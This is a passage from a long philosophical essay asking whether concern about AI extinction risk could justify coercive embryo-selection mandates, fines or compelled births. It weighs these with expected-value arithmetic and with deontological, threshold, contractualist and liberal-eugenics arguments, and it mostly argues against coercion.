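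The mandate would also be expensive. If IVF and testing cost $20,000 per birth, treating the unwilling couples would cost about $29 billion a year, or $80 million for each present life saved. Masrani takes from Greaves and MacAskill a rate of three lives saved for every $10,000 spent on malaria prevention. If that rate held at this scale, the same money could save more than eight million people. Someone who counts only present lives should therefore reject the mandate. They should also reject the subsidy, at least as a protection against extinction, because it too costs $80 million per life saved. They could still support cheaper kinds of encouragement, such as advice for couples who are having IVF anyway and would pay only for the test.

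Sixty per cent may be too optimistic. *Genetic Interventions*, a set of slides Bostrom made for the US National Academies, collects American polls on the subject. In 1969, 18 per cent of people said they would use IVF if they were infertile. By 1978, after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, 53 per cent said so. In a 2004 survey, 68 per cent approved of selecting embryos to avoid a fatal childhood disease, but only 28 per cent approved of selecting for strength or intelligence. The rise between 1969 and 1978 suggests that people can quickly accept a reproductive technology once they have seen it work. But the polls in those two years asked about treatment for infertility, and couples who can conceive without help have much less reason to go through IVF. People may also approve of embryo selection without being willing to use it themselves.

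If only 28 per cent of couples chose selection, the subsidy would add 32 exceptional people and a mandate would add another 81. The calculated benefit of a mandate is therefore greatest in a country where most people object to selection, which is also where a mandate would wrong the most people.

Another alternative to coercion is to wait longer for voluntary selection to work. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, concluded that selection alone would probably have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, though large effects could accumulate over several generations. In the example, four generations that each gained 2.5 points would raise the average IQ to 110, and about 1,500 children a year would then be exceptional. But that would take about a century, and many people who fear AI don't expect to have that long.

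The example also assumes that parents always pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. In an interview with Russell Warne, *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Anomaly discusses why most parents don't. They may care more about avoiding a disease that runs in the family. If half of all couples chose for reasons unrelated to intelligence, universal testing would add about 57 exceptional people instead of 113. A state that wanted all 113 would have to choose embryos on the parents' behalf, which is much more intrusive than requiring a test.

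*Stapledon's Catastrophe*, an opinion piece in Schweizer Monat, predicts that parents given a free choice would select for extraversion at the expense of intelligence, because outgoing people do better socially and have more children. It regards this as an existential risk in itself. The title refers to a 1937 novel by Olaf Stapledon in which a civilisation breeds itself into incompetence. The prediction rests partly on surveys of the traits women want in hypothetical children and partly on what the author calls "casual observation". The New Atlantis reports instead that people seem to want intelligence in their children more than anything except health. Its evidence comes from the egg-donation market, where one agency calls finding Ivy League donors its "number one priority". People who buy eggs are not typical parents, and neither source settles what most couples would choose. The Schweizer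 Monat piece is sceptical of embryo selection altogether, but someone who accepted premise 1 could read its prediction as a reason to take the choice away from parents.

### Bans, fines and compelled births

Premise 3 needs only one coercive policy that does better than encouragement, so each has to be judged separately.

Preventing births cannot directly increase the number of exceptional people. Suppose a state stopped 100,000 births in a group whose children would have had an average IQ of 85. Fewer than one in three million of those children would have had an IQ above 160, so the ban would probably prevent no exceptional births. It would slightly raise the generation's average IQ by leaving some people out, but that doesn't help because the proponents' argument depends on particular people solving hard problems. A defender of the ban could say that it frees money for research or schools,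 but a government can fund those without deciding who may have children. So premise 3 fails for sterilisation and bans on reproduction, however many future lives are at stake.

A fine would have a small positive effect. If it persuaded half the couples who had turned down the subsidy, it would add about 23 exceptional people a year, compared with 45 under a full mandate, while 720,000 couples would still refuse and pay the fine.

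By this arithmetic, compelling people to have children does far better than mandating embryo selection, even though it is one of the worst policies on the list and the mandate is much milder. In a group of children whose average IQ is 115, one standard deviation above the population mean, about 1,350 in a million are exceptional, which is about 43 times the usual rate. A state could therefore add 113 exceptional people with about 84,000 compelled births, or about 740 births for each exceptional person. Universal embryo selection would need 3.6 million couples to add the same number, or about 32,000 couples for each exceptional person.

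The figure of 43 is too high for any real programme. It requires the children to average 115, and the children of high-scoring parents usually score closer to the mean than their parents do. If they kept half of their parents' advantage, the parents would need an average IQ of 130. The children's scores would also vary somewhat less than the whole population's, making extreme scores rarer. But even a multiple of 20 would leave compelled births well ahead of compelled selection.

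A government could get most of the same children without force. The New Atlantis describes a market that already pays young women from elite universities for their eggs. If the state spent $200,000 on each of 84,000 births, paying willing donors and surrogate mothers on behalf of couples who want children, the total would be about $17 billion, and the scheme would add 113 exceptional people. Forcing IVF on unwilling couples would cost $29 billion and add 45. Benson-Tilsen would object to choosing whom to pay. But to establish premise 3, a critic has to show that coercion beats both this scheme and a subsidy for embryo selection, and explain why the state could not find enough volunteers.

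### The costs of force

A mandate would require women who could conceive naturally to undergo IVF. Each would have to take hormones for about ten days, and then a doctor would pass a needle through the wall of her vagina to collect the eggs. If one woman in a hundred suffered a serious complication, forcing 1.44 million women through this every year would seriously injure 14,400 of them. Set against 360 expected lives, that is a heavy cost. Set against 450 million, it hardly registers. (Whether anyone may do this to a woman without her consent, whatever the numbers, is a question about rights.)

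IVF also often fails. Selection doubles the rate of exceptional children, so if the mandate left half the unwilling couples childless, those couples as a group would have no more exceptional children than they would have had without it.

Coercion would force people to rely on a test that doctors do not trust. According to Noema's *Optimized Offspring*, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it for now. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a prediction must be to justify choosing an embryo. If a government required the test, it would repeat any mistake in the score across a whole generation, rather than just letting couples waste their own money on it.

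Part of the worry about diversity is that if every couple had to use the same official score, the state might gradually breed out unusual combinations of traits that the score misses. A commenter in the discussion *Constructing fictional eugenics (LW edition)* thought that a society hoping to produce geniuses would probably want "a very diverse mix". One generation of choosing among each couple's own five embryos would do little harm to diversity, since all five come from the same two parents. The danger is greater with stronger methods, or if the policy continues for centuries.

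Backlash could do more damage sooner. If repeated selection in the laboratory ever added the 50 IQ points that Benson-Tilsen estimates, the average child born this way would have an IQ of 150, and one in four would exceed 160. If 1 per cent of couples chose the method, they would have about 9,000 exceptional children a year. If the method has a 10 per cent chance of ever working, the expected number is 900 a year. If anger at a mandate then raised the chance of a permanent ban on the research by five percentage points, the expected loss would be 45 children a year, which would cancel out the 45 people the mandate gained. Five points is a plausible guess, because several European countries already ban polygenic selection without a mandate to provoke them.

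The mandate might also make permanent dictatorship more likely, and such a dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. In the example, a mandate lowers extinction risk by 45 in a billion more than the subsidy does. It would do more harm than good if it raised the probability of an equally bad permanent dictatorship by more than that amount, which is about one in 22 million. Assuming a larger future would not change this threshold, because the dictatorship would destroy the value of that future too.

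That makes the argument better than most of the others, but it has two weaknesses. First, it works only if the political risk exceeds the benefit, and the benefit is tiny only because we assumed that each exceptional person lowers extinction risk very little. If each lowered it by one in 100,000, the mandate would be worth having unless it raised the chance of permanent tyranny by about one in 2,200 or more. Second, mild coercion may not threaten democracy. Many democracies fine parents who keep their children out of school, and nobody thinks this is leading them to permanent tyranny. The argument is therefore much more convincing against forcing women to give birth than against taxing couples who refuse a test.

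### More intelligence could increase the danger

So far the example has assumed that exceptional people make extinction less likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *New Paper* (2013) leaves open whether iterated embryo selection, a proposed way of selecting embryos over several generations in the laboratory, would improve the odds of safe AI. A smarter humanity might be wiser and more likely to get AI right. But the work of building AGI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe, so a larger supply of talent might speed up AGI more than safety.

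Benson-Tilsen develops the same worry at length in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He warns that he doesn't believe many of the reasons he lists, though some give him "real pause". One is that speculative research into new kinds of AI depends on rare insights, so it would benefit a great deal from exceptional minds. Governments would struggle to detect this research because it needs only ordinary computers. Large training runs need fewer brilliant ideas, but the companies running them can offer money and prestige to gifted young people. Regulation would speed up much less, because officials need time to understand the danger and negotiate with each other, and most are already adults whom embryo selection can't help.

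He also suggests that safety research requires patience, humility and good judgement, which IQ measures poorly. He compares raising IQ without these traits to suddenly giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. This also answers his own reversal test, because if today's institutions have adapted to today's people, a rapid change in either direction could make them worse at controlling dangerous technology.

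One of his distinctions counts particularly against a mandate. He thinks safety research benefits mainly from extremely intelligent people, while AI development also benefits from people who are only somewhat more intelligent than average. In the example, universal selection adds 113 people a year with IQs above 160, but about 38,000 with IQs above 130. If he is right, raising everyone's IQ by 2.5 points mostly produces the kind of talent that would bring AGI closer.

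Uncertainty about whether exceptional people lower or raise extinction risk quickly shrinks the expected benefit. Suppose an exceptional person has a 55 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by as much. The expected benefit of each person is then a tenth of what we assumed, and the mandate's extra 45 people save 36 present lives instead of 360. If the odds are reversed, the mandate loses 36 lives, or 45 million if $10^{16}$ lives are at stake. The prospect of a huge future makes it very important to get the direction right, but it isn't evidence for either direction.

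This doubt applies to encouragement too. If exceptional people are dangerous on balance, then the 68 people added by the subsidy do more harm than the 45 added by the mandate. To distinguish the two policies, a proponent has to identify dangers that come from coercion itself, and Benson-Tilsen names a few. A regime that forces its people to enhance their children might later force the children to work on AGI. Countries that quarrelled over enhancement might be unable to agree on limits to AI. Enhanced people who faced persecution might grow up hostile or reckless. These dangers are plausible, but they are predictions about politics several decades away, and the last two could also arise under a voluntary programme that became controversial enough.

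### Fanaticism and tiny probabilities

A couple that refuses embryo selection lowers its chance of having an exceptional child by about three in 100,000. Such a child would lower extinction risk by one in a billion, so the refusal raises that risk by about three in a hundred trillion. With $10^{16}$ lives at stake, this is an expected loss of about 300 lives. If we count only people now alive, about 4,000 refusals would produce an expected loss of one life.

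Philosophers call the rule behind the first answer fanaticism. Under this rule, we should give up any certain benefit for any chance above zero, however small, of a large enough prize. Expected value leads to fanaticism whenever there is no limit on how valuable an outcome can be. Bostrom has also considered a 1 per cent chance that the future will contain $10^{54}$ simulated lives. With numbers like that, the calculation favours a mandate that is only slightly more likely to help than to harm, even without evidence that it is likely to help.

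One response is to treat any probability below some threshold, say one in a million, as zero. In the example, a year of the mandate lowers extinction risk by only 45 in a billion more than the subsidy does, so its added benefit counts as zero and only the harm to couples remains, which rules out coercion. But the subsidy lowers the risk by 68 in a billion, which is also below the threshold, so the extinction case for encouragement fails too.

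A proponent could try to set the threshold between the two, which in this example means above 45 and below 68 in a billion. The only reason to choose such a number would be that it gives the desired answer. If voluntary uptake falls to 28 per cent, no threshold can include the subsidy's effect and exclude the mandate's, because the subsidy then lowers the risk by 32 in a billion and the mandate by a further 81. A threshold can separate the two policies in this way only if more than half of couples would volunteer.

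The result also depends on whether we assess the mandate over one year or many. Over 50 years, it would lower extinction risk by a little more than two in a million compared with the subsidy, enough to count under the one-in-a-million rule. Under that rule, a government would have no reason to impose the mandate for one year but might have a reason to impose it for 50. Similarly, the chance of dying on a short drive is well under one in a million, but people sensibly wear seat belts because they will make thousands of such trips.

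Benson-Tilsen estimates a reduction of about a percentage point, which is far above any reasonable threshold. His case for encouragement would therefore still hold, and so would the case for any coercive policy expected to achieve a similar reduction.

### What stronger methods would change

Nearly all the factual objections to a mandate depend on how little selection among five embryos achieves. Suppose a laboratory method added 50 points and worked safely for every couple. If 60 per cent volunteered, they would have about 545,000 exceptional children a year, and a mandate would add another 364,000. The state would have to force only four couples for each exceptional person, compared with 32,000 under selection among five embryos. If each exceptional person still lowered extinction risk by one in a billion, the mandate would save about 2.9 million more present lives than the subsidy for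 each year's births. This result doesn't depend on assumptions about the distant future, and the reduction in risk, about one in 2,700, is too large to dismiss as a tiny probability.

A proponent could reply that so many exceptional people aren't needed. The example assumes the 900,000th is as useful as the first, but Denecke and Korpan thought the outcome depends on a few hundred engineers and mathematicians. Suppose alignment is solvable and each exceptional person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of solving it. At least one of the 9,000 born each year to the most willing 1 per cent of couples would then almost certainly succeed, and a mandate would add very little. So a proponent who believes a handful of brilliant people could save the world has a better factual case against compulsion than one who thinks each exceptional person helps only a little.

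This reply works only if enough couples volunteer and there is time for their children to grow up. A mandate might again make a real difference if nearly everyone refused, or if AGI were so close that only the first few cohorts could contribute.

New technology could also make coercion less invasive. Shulman and Bostrom thought that embryo selection could have very large effects if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. Clinics could then make eggs from a sample of a woman's skin or blood, so the state would not have to force anyone through egg retrieval, though women would still have to carry the chosen embryos. A mandate today would force 1.44 million women a year through egg retrieval to gain 45 exceptional people. Someone who opposes it only for that reason would have to reconsider if a mandate began with a blood sample and gained 364,000.

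## Whether rights can block coercion when extinction is at stake

A woman may object to compulsory IVF because she thinks the state has no right to use her body for other people's benefit, however many exceptional children that would produce. On her view, the state lacks this right even if it takes only a blood sample and would save millions of people. If she is right, premise 1 is false, because a policy can do more good than harm and still be wrong. Philosophers call this kind of view deontological.

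The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007, last revised 2024), by the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, describes one such theory, under which nobody may use a person's body, labour or talents without consent to bring about a good result. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others, because the five need his body. But a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, because the five would be just as safe if the one had never been on the track.

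This principle helps explain why compulsory selection is harder to defend than quarantine. The public would be just as safe if the quarantined traveller did not exist, whereas a selection mandate works only by using the women it forces. But the principle also rules out conscription, which many people accept when a country is fighting for survival. It does not rule out a ban on having children, because a ban does not use the people it leaves childless. A proponent who wants to rule out all coercion therefore needs to appeal to other rights too, such as a right against bodily interference and a right to have a family.

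### Constraints with no exceptions

Absolutists think that no amount of good can justify certain acts. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes, which applies literally when extinction is at stake. If forcing a woman to have her eggs collected is absolutely wrong, the number of future lives at stake makes no difference.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known modern defence of rights as side-constraints, which are limits on how anyone may pursue a goal. On this view, a state may not violate one person's rights even to prevent several other violations. Readers disagree about whether Nozick allowed exceptions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, reads him as holding that violating a person's rights against coercion is always wrong. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*,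 cite his remark that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override those rights. Nozick wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question, so neither reading deserves much confidence. If he did allow an exception for moral horrors, human extinction would surely qualify.

An absolutist also has to say which acts the constraint covers. If it covers all coercion, it rules out taxing people to fund a subsidy, so only private donors may encourage embryo selection. If it covers only forced medical treatment and forced pregnancy, it allows those taxes, but it also allows a government to fine couples who turn the subsidy down.

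Risk makes absolutism harder to apply. Huemer asks what an absolutist should do about an act that might break an absolute rule. If any chance of breaking the rule makes an act wrong, almost every act is wrong. If the rule applies only when we are certain that an act would break it, it almost never applies. If it applies only above some probability of breaking it, two acts can each be permissible although doing both is not. In his example, someone who thinks it absolutely wrong to punish a person known to be innocent still has to decide whether to run courts that will, over the years, certainly convict some innocent people.

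A large subsidy for embryo selection has the same problem. If 60 per cent of couples in the illustrative country accepted it, clinics would treat about 2.2 million women a year. If a husband or relative had forced one in 10,000 of these women to attend, clinics would collect eggs from about 200 unwilling women a year. An absolutist who tolerates no risk of forced treatment would therefore have to oppose the subsidy.

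The traditional solution is to forbid only intended harm. A government that offers a subsidy foresees that a few patients will be unwilling, but it doesn't want them to be, and it can screen for them. A government that orders unwilling women into clinics, by contrast, intends to force them. Huemer points out that people can be wrong about their own intentions, but the wording of a mandate would leave little doubt about the government's.

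An absolute rule against intentionally forcing people into medical treatment or pregnancy permits encouragement and forbids the worst coercion, however high the stakes. But most people would find the rule hard to accept in an extreme case. If forcing one woman to take a blood test would certainly prevent extinction, an absolutist would have to let eight billion people die, including her.

### A threshold of one million lives

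Moore calls himself a threshold deontologist, meaning he thinks rights hold against ordinary gains but give way when enough is at stake. As Alexander describes Moore's position in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), we may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but if we can save enough people, the same act becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory.

Suppose the threshold for forcing couples to use embryo selection is one million lives. Whether the illustrative mandate meets that threshold depends on what counts toward the million.

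| What the million measures | Figure for the mandate | Does it reach a million? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved, present people only | About 900 | No |
| Expected lives saved, with $10^{16}$ future people | 1.1 billion | Yes |
| Expected lives saved per couple, with $10^{16}$ future people | About 310 | No |
| Deaths if the disaster happens, at any probability | 8 billion | Yes |

If the comparison is with a subsidy that 60 per cent of couples accept, the first two figures fall to 360 million and 450 million, but the answers don't change.

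The third row matters because Moore's examples involve one victim, whereas the mandate would force 1.44 million couples a year. If a state may wrong one person only to save a million, it seems odd that it may wrong 1.44 million people to save the same million. Requiring a million lives for each couple is a much stricter test, but the mandate would still pass if the future held about $3 \times 10^{19}$ people. Schmidt and Barrett report that Greaves and MacAskill's estimates run from $10^{18}$ to $10^{45}$ when they allow for space settlement or digital minds, and most of that range exceeds the required number.

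A threshold based only on the size of the possible disaster gives hardly any protection. Extinction would kill far more than a million people, so any policy with even the smallest chance of preventing it would pass. Such a threshold would also let the president in Häggström's example destroy Germany to remove a one-in-a-million danger.

Nozick gives neither a number nor a probability in his remark about moral horrors. The remark fits the test based only on the size of the disaster, but it is too little evidence that he would have accepted that test.

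Moore's position, as Alexander describes it, is closer to counting expected present lives. Alexander refers both to the number of innocent people the act can save and to the number at risk. In their usual example, a hidden nuclear bomb that torture would reveal, the two numbers are the same. With extinction they are very different, because 8 billion people are at risk and the mandate saves 900 in expectation. But Alexander puts particular weight on averting horrible consequences rather than making people better off, and he counts people saved from death or torture, which doesn't include people who are never born. If only deaths count, the mandate falls short by a factor of about 1,100.

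According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander, a critic of thresholds, thinks that anyone judging a risky act must discount its good consequences by the chance that they won't occur. This supports counting expected lives. But he also thinks that benefits obtained by using someone without consent cannot help justify the act, so he would ignore any benefits of forced IVF.

Moore could make his test stricter by requiring that coercion be the only way to prevent the disaster and that it be likely to work, as torture is in the bomb example. Under the first requirement, a state could not impose a mandate if paid egg donors and surrogate mothers would produce as many exceptional children, even if the mandate were cheaper.

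A requirement that force be likely to work would help proponents more. The illustrative mandate has about a 1 in 22 million chance of preventing extinction, and that chance is no higher if we assume a larger future population. Encouragement doesn't have to meet the requirement if it violates nobody's rights. This version of threshold deontology therefore permits encouragement and forbids the mandate, however many future people there might be.

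The requirement is difficult to make strict, though. If locking up an innocent man for one night had a 10 per cent chance of preventing extinction, most people would lock him up. The necessary probability must therefore be lower for milder wrongs, and a fine is fairly mild. Huemer's problem about combining acts also arises again with stronger methods. In the example where a laboratory method adds 50 IQ points, each year of a mandate lowers extinction risk by about 1 in 2,700. A government that judged each year separately might never begin, even though 27 years together would lower the risk by about one percentage point.

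### The charge that any threshold is arbitrary

Alexander objects that nobody can explain why a threshold should be where it is. If we may torture one innocent person to save a thousand, why isn't the threshold 900 or 2,000? He also describes a strange result. If the threshold is a thousand and 999 people are in danger, someone could push one more person into danger and then permissibly save everybody by killing an innocent person whom it was wrong to kill a moment earlier.

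Something similar could happen with a mandate that would save 999,999 present lives in expectation, if the cut-off for permitting coercion were a million. Because AI threatens everybody alive, each new baby is another person who might be saved. Each birth adds only about one 8,000th of a life to the expected total, so about 8,000 extra births, fewer than the illustrative country has in a day, would bring it to a million. A government could therefore gain permission to force women through IVF by encouraging other people to have larger families. That is absurd, although the absurdity comes from the precise cut-off and would be less striking with a vague one.

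Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a book about Alexander's work, that a threshold belongs within deontology because the more stringent obligation prevails both below and above it. The obligation not to torture is more stringent until enough lives are at stake that the obligation to save them outweighs it.

This explains why there should be a threshold but not where it should be. That may be all right in ordinary cases, since many sensible distinctions are vague. We can't say how many minutes make someone late for dinner, but two hours is late. Similarly, a proponent of embryo selection can say that 360 lives are too few to justify a mandate without knowing exactly how many would be enough.

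Leaving the threshold vague helps less when estimates of the lives the mandate would save range from 360 to 450 million. A proponent who accepts the higher estimate and then sets the threshold at 500 million has chosen that number to get the answer she wants.

A fixed threshold also gives little guidance once the stakes have passed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists disagree about whether ordinary consequentialist reasoning then applies or whether a wrong still counts for more when the agent commits it. If consequentialist reasoning applies, a government whose stakes exceed a million lives may choose between a fine, a mandate and compelled births by asking which does the most good. In the illustrative example, compelled births did the most good until the options included paying volunteers.

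Moore's threshold therefore permits encouragement but not the mandate if we count only present lives and the methods are weak. If we also count $10^{16}$ future lives, it permits both.

### Rights of different strength

Rights also differ in strength, which gives a proponent her best reply to the dilemma. She can say that the stakes outweigh the moral objections to voluntary selection, and that the objections to force are much stronger. Some threshold deontologists use a sliding scale, on which a more serious wrong takes more to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby.

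One objection to voluntary selection is that it threatens the child's right to an open future, which is her right to reach adulthood with the main choices about her life still hers to make. Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos threatens that right very little, since a few extra IQ points probably open more careers than they close. Pressure from parents who expect a genius could do more harm, but parents can pressure any child, selected or not.

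Inequality is a stronger objection. Schmidt and Barrett distinguish three ways it might be bad: it might have bad effects, it might involve relationships in which some people dominate others, and it might be bad in itself. Embryo selection that only the rich could afford might be bad in all three ways. But governments often accept some inequality for the sake of other goods, and they could reduce it here by subsidising embryo selection for everyone.

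The remaining objection is that selection implies that disabled people's lives are worth less. The insult may be real and painful, but people don't usually have a right to stop others from making a private choice because it seems to insult them.

Forced egg collection is a serious and certain intrusion on a particular woman's body, and forced childlessness takes away what many people want most. It is reasonable to think that either needs far more justification than a subsidy that widens inequality.

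The stakes can then be high enough to outweigh the objections to encouragement but not the claims against force. If $L_e$ is the expected number of lives that encouragement saves and $L_m$ is the further number that a mandate saves, the reply needs

$$L_e \geq T_w \quad \text{and} \quad L_m < T_s$$

Suppose the threshold for the weaker objections, $T_w$, is 500 lives and the threshold for forced treatment, $T_s$, is a million. If we count only present people, the subsidy saves about 540 lives and the mandate saves another 360, so only the subsidy is permissible.

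Both numbers grow with the size of the future. With these thresholds, the reply works if between about 7 billion and 22 trillion lives are at stake. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of a hundred trillion is above that range. With stronger technology, the reply would fail even if we counted only present people, because a mandate for the 50-point method would save about 2.9 million more present lives than the subsidy.

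A proponent could make the reply hold as the stakes grow by treating the right against forced treatment as absolute and accepting the extreme case about the blood test. She could instead limit what counts towards the threshold, perhaps by counting only people alive now. No policy could then save more than eight billion lives, but for the right to block coercion whatever the technology, the threshold would have to be above eight billion, which amounts to an absolute right. Or she could deny that small benefits to different people add up.

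The sliding scale also comes close to restoring premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it may be equivalent to a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongs. The test would become

$$\Delta p \times V > w \times C$$

where $w$ is the extra weight. A larger $w$ makes force harder to justify, but a sufficiently large $V$ will still justify it.

Mild coercion is a more immediate difficulty. A $5,000 fine is much less serious than forced surgery, and some people would think it less serious than dividing society into selected and unselected classes. If the stakes outweigh a serious worry about equality, they may well outweigh the objection to a fine. Because rights differ in strength, moderate stakes can justify encouragement without justifying forced treatment, but they may also justify fines.

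### Greaves and MacAskill on serious constraints

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, are more careful about rights than Torres's account of longtermism might suggest. They argue that if an option has far better effects than the alternatives, requires comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and violates no serious constraint, the agent ought to choose something close to the best. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper also lists the absence of serious moral constraints as a separate condition.

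That principle suits a donor deciding where to give money. It could support paying for willing couples to select embryos, if this were among the best uses of the money. It neither supports nor forbids forced IVF, which violates a serious constraint if anything does, because it leaves open what to do when high stakes conflict with such a constraint.

Other versions are broader. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen reads Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 manuscript as relying on what he calls the Stakes Principle, under which constraints tend to be insignificant when enough value is at stake. Schmidt and Barrett use a similar premise when they adapt the argument to institutions. A government that accepted the broad version could argue directly from the size of the future to a mandate, so a proponent who wants to stop at encouragement needs the exception for serious constraints.

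*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a reply to critics, calls the narrower principle "extremely modest", since moderate deontologists already let stakes override even the most serious constraints. This is a fair defence of Greaves and MacAskill, but it is a problem for proponents of embryo selection. If the principle is modest because moderate deontologists accept something stronger, then whether coercion is permissible depends on that stronger view.

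The same essay says that good people want to act well and don't stop at doing their duty. This is consistent with encouraging embryo selection. A donor can have an excellent reason to fund it, and a couple an excellent reason to use it, without either having a duty to do so. Punishing a couple for declining to do something admirable is harder to justify than punishing them for breaking a duty.

Schmidt and Barrett also discuss Ross Mittiga's proposal that governments may legitimately use emergency powers against climate change that would be illegitimate in normal times. Someone could say the same about AI. Schmidt and Barrett think most theorists would disagree, because doing enough good does not give a state the right to rule as it likes. The danger from AI might also last for decades, and they warn that a permanent state of emergency should worry longtermists too.

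### What future lives can justify

Mogensen argues that the Stakes Principle is false. In a case he takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful shocks. Freeing him means interrupting a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think we should free him no matter how many viewers this annoys, even though the total enjoyment lost could be enormous.

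A defender of the Stakes Principle might say that freeing Jones is the better outcome. Mogensen replies that relieving a large group of people in slightly less pain than Jones is better than relieving Jones, and that relieving a still larger group in slightly less pain than the first is better again. After enough steps, the group is the viewers. If each outcome is better than the one before, letting enough people watch the match is better than freeing Jones. We still ought to free him, so a great deal of value can be at stake without determining what we ought to do.

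We can't infer much about coercion to prevent extinction from the football example, because missing a match is trivial compared with dying. Mogensen agrees that the choice between present and future people depends on something else. He discusses Hiroko, who will have a blind child if she conceives now and a different, sighted child if she waits a year. Assuming that blindness makes a life go less well, he thinks it would be better for her to wait. But he argues that she may have no obligation to, since the blind child would have a good life and would not otherwise exist.

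He supports this by varying Hiroko's options. She could permissibly have a blind child if the only alternative were no child, and she could permissibly have no child if the only alternative were a sighted one. Anyone who thinks she must choose a sighted child over a blind one should explain why a duty appears when both are possible. He also observes that hardly anyone thinks a woman must delay pregnancy to have a child with better than normal senses. Selecting a healthy embryo for higher intelligence resembles that case, so parents who decline probably violate no duty to their child. The extinction argument, however, concerns what the child might do for everyone else.

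Mogensen uses a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert to explain how something can be better but not obligatory. A reason can be strong enough to justify an act without being strong enough to require it. You may break a lunch appointment to save a stranger's life at great risk to your own. You may also stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk, but you may not break the appointment just to play video games. So the reason to save the stranger can justify breaking a promise, even though it can't require you to give up the video games.

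On one view that Mogensen develops, the good lives of additional future people can justify bringing those people into existence but never require it. A government would then have no duty to impose a mandate for the sake of $10^{16}$ people who might otherwise never exist, although it could still have duties to the eight billion who are already alive.

That is only half of what a proponent needs, because the reductio claims that coercion would be justified, and on Mogensen's view future lives can still justify acts. This is how he explains why a couple may have a child even if it means extra burdens for their existing children or the environment. He does not say that future lives could justify forcing a woman to have IVF, and he could consistently deny it. But his distinction alone only permits encouragement and removes one source of a duty to coerce. It leaves open whether a government may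 coerce.

### Small chances for very many people

Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) offers a better basis for blocking coercion. Curran argues that longtermism conflicts with a plausible doubt about adding up different people's claims. Many deontologists compare what each person stands to gain or lose, and don't let many people's tiny claims outweigh one person's serious claim. According to Curran, each future person typically has only an extremely weak claim to efforts to prevent catastrophe, whether we look at each person's prospects in advance or at how things might turn out.

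In the illustrative example, the mandate improves each living person's chance of escaping extinction by about 1 in 22 million compared with the subsidy. Each unwilling woman would certainly undergo hormone treatment and egg collection, and might have a 1 in 100 chance of a serious complication. If claims are compared one person at a time, hers is much stronger than anyone else's. Raising the number of future people from $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ makes no difference, because it adds weak claims without making any of them stronger.

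Curran similarly argues, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to each person it affects. A woman forced into a clinic has an obvious complaint, while a person who would face an extra 1 in 22 million chance of dying without that coercion has only a very slight one.

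Unlike a fixed threshold, this view can permit encouragement and forbid the mandate however many future people are at stake. Willing couples have no complaint about a subsidy, and each taxpayer loses little. But the view also removes much of the argument for giving embryo selection priority. If a hundred trillion weak claims can't outweigh one woman's claim against forced IVF, they can't outweigh the claim of a child whom malaria treatment would save either. A donor then has no reason to think encouragement is urgent just because the future could hold so many people.

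Mogensen points out a serious problem with judging people's claims only by how much each person's own chances would improve. Suppose we can either save one dying patient or prevent millions of deaths by vaccinating a whole population. Each vaccinated person might gain only a tiny chance of survival, so under this rule we should save the patient, a conclusion he thinks nobody should accept.

Someone who looks at how things will turn out can avoid this result. A vaccination campaign will almost certainly save some people from dying, and each of them has as strong a claim as the patient, even though we can't name them in advance, whereas the mandate will almost certainly save nobody. This distinction seems sensible, but when there are many separate dangers, a government that relies on it might reject a thousand useful precautions because each would probably make no difference, and leave its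 people facing a large risk that the precautions together would have removed.

The protection also weakens if a policy would lower the risk substantially. Benson-Tilsen estimates that bringing strong amplification forward by ten years would lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. A coercive policy that achieved as much would spare each person it protected a 1 in 100 chance of death, which is a serious risk to ask anyone to bear. If the state needed only blood samples and small fines, some of the people it protected might have stronger claims than the people it forced. But if it needed unwilling women to carry pregnancies, a contractualist could still reasonably say that nobody may demand that much of another person to avoid a 1 in 100 chance of death.

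## Voluntary choice as a political principle

Philosophers are unlikely to agree soon on when high stakes justify overriding rights. Many supporters of embryo selection instead propose the political rule that governments should leave genetic choices to parents. People can accept this rule for different reasons, much as Catholics and atheists can both accept freedom of religion. But the rule answers the reductio only if it would still hold when people in power believe that humanity's survival depends on what parents choose.

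### Liberal eugenics and its critics

The philosopher Nicholas Agar described one version of this principle in his 1998 article *Liberal Eugenics*. Earlier eugenicists wanted the state to decide who was fit to reproduce. Agar's liberal state is neutral about which traits are best. It makes sure parents have good information and lets them follow their own values. Musical parents might hope for a musical child, and other parents might not select at all.

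Neutrality is a good answer to a government that claims to know which lives are best, but a weaker answer to one that wants more researchers to prevent an AI catastrophe. The second government need not think a researcher's life is better than a musician's, just as a country that conscripts soldiers because it needs them doesn't claim that they lead the best lives.

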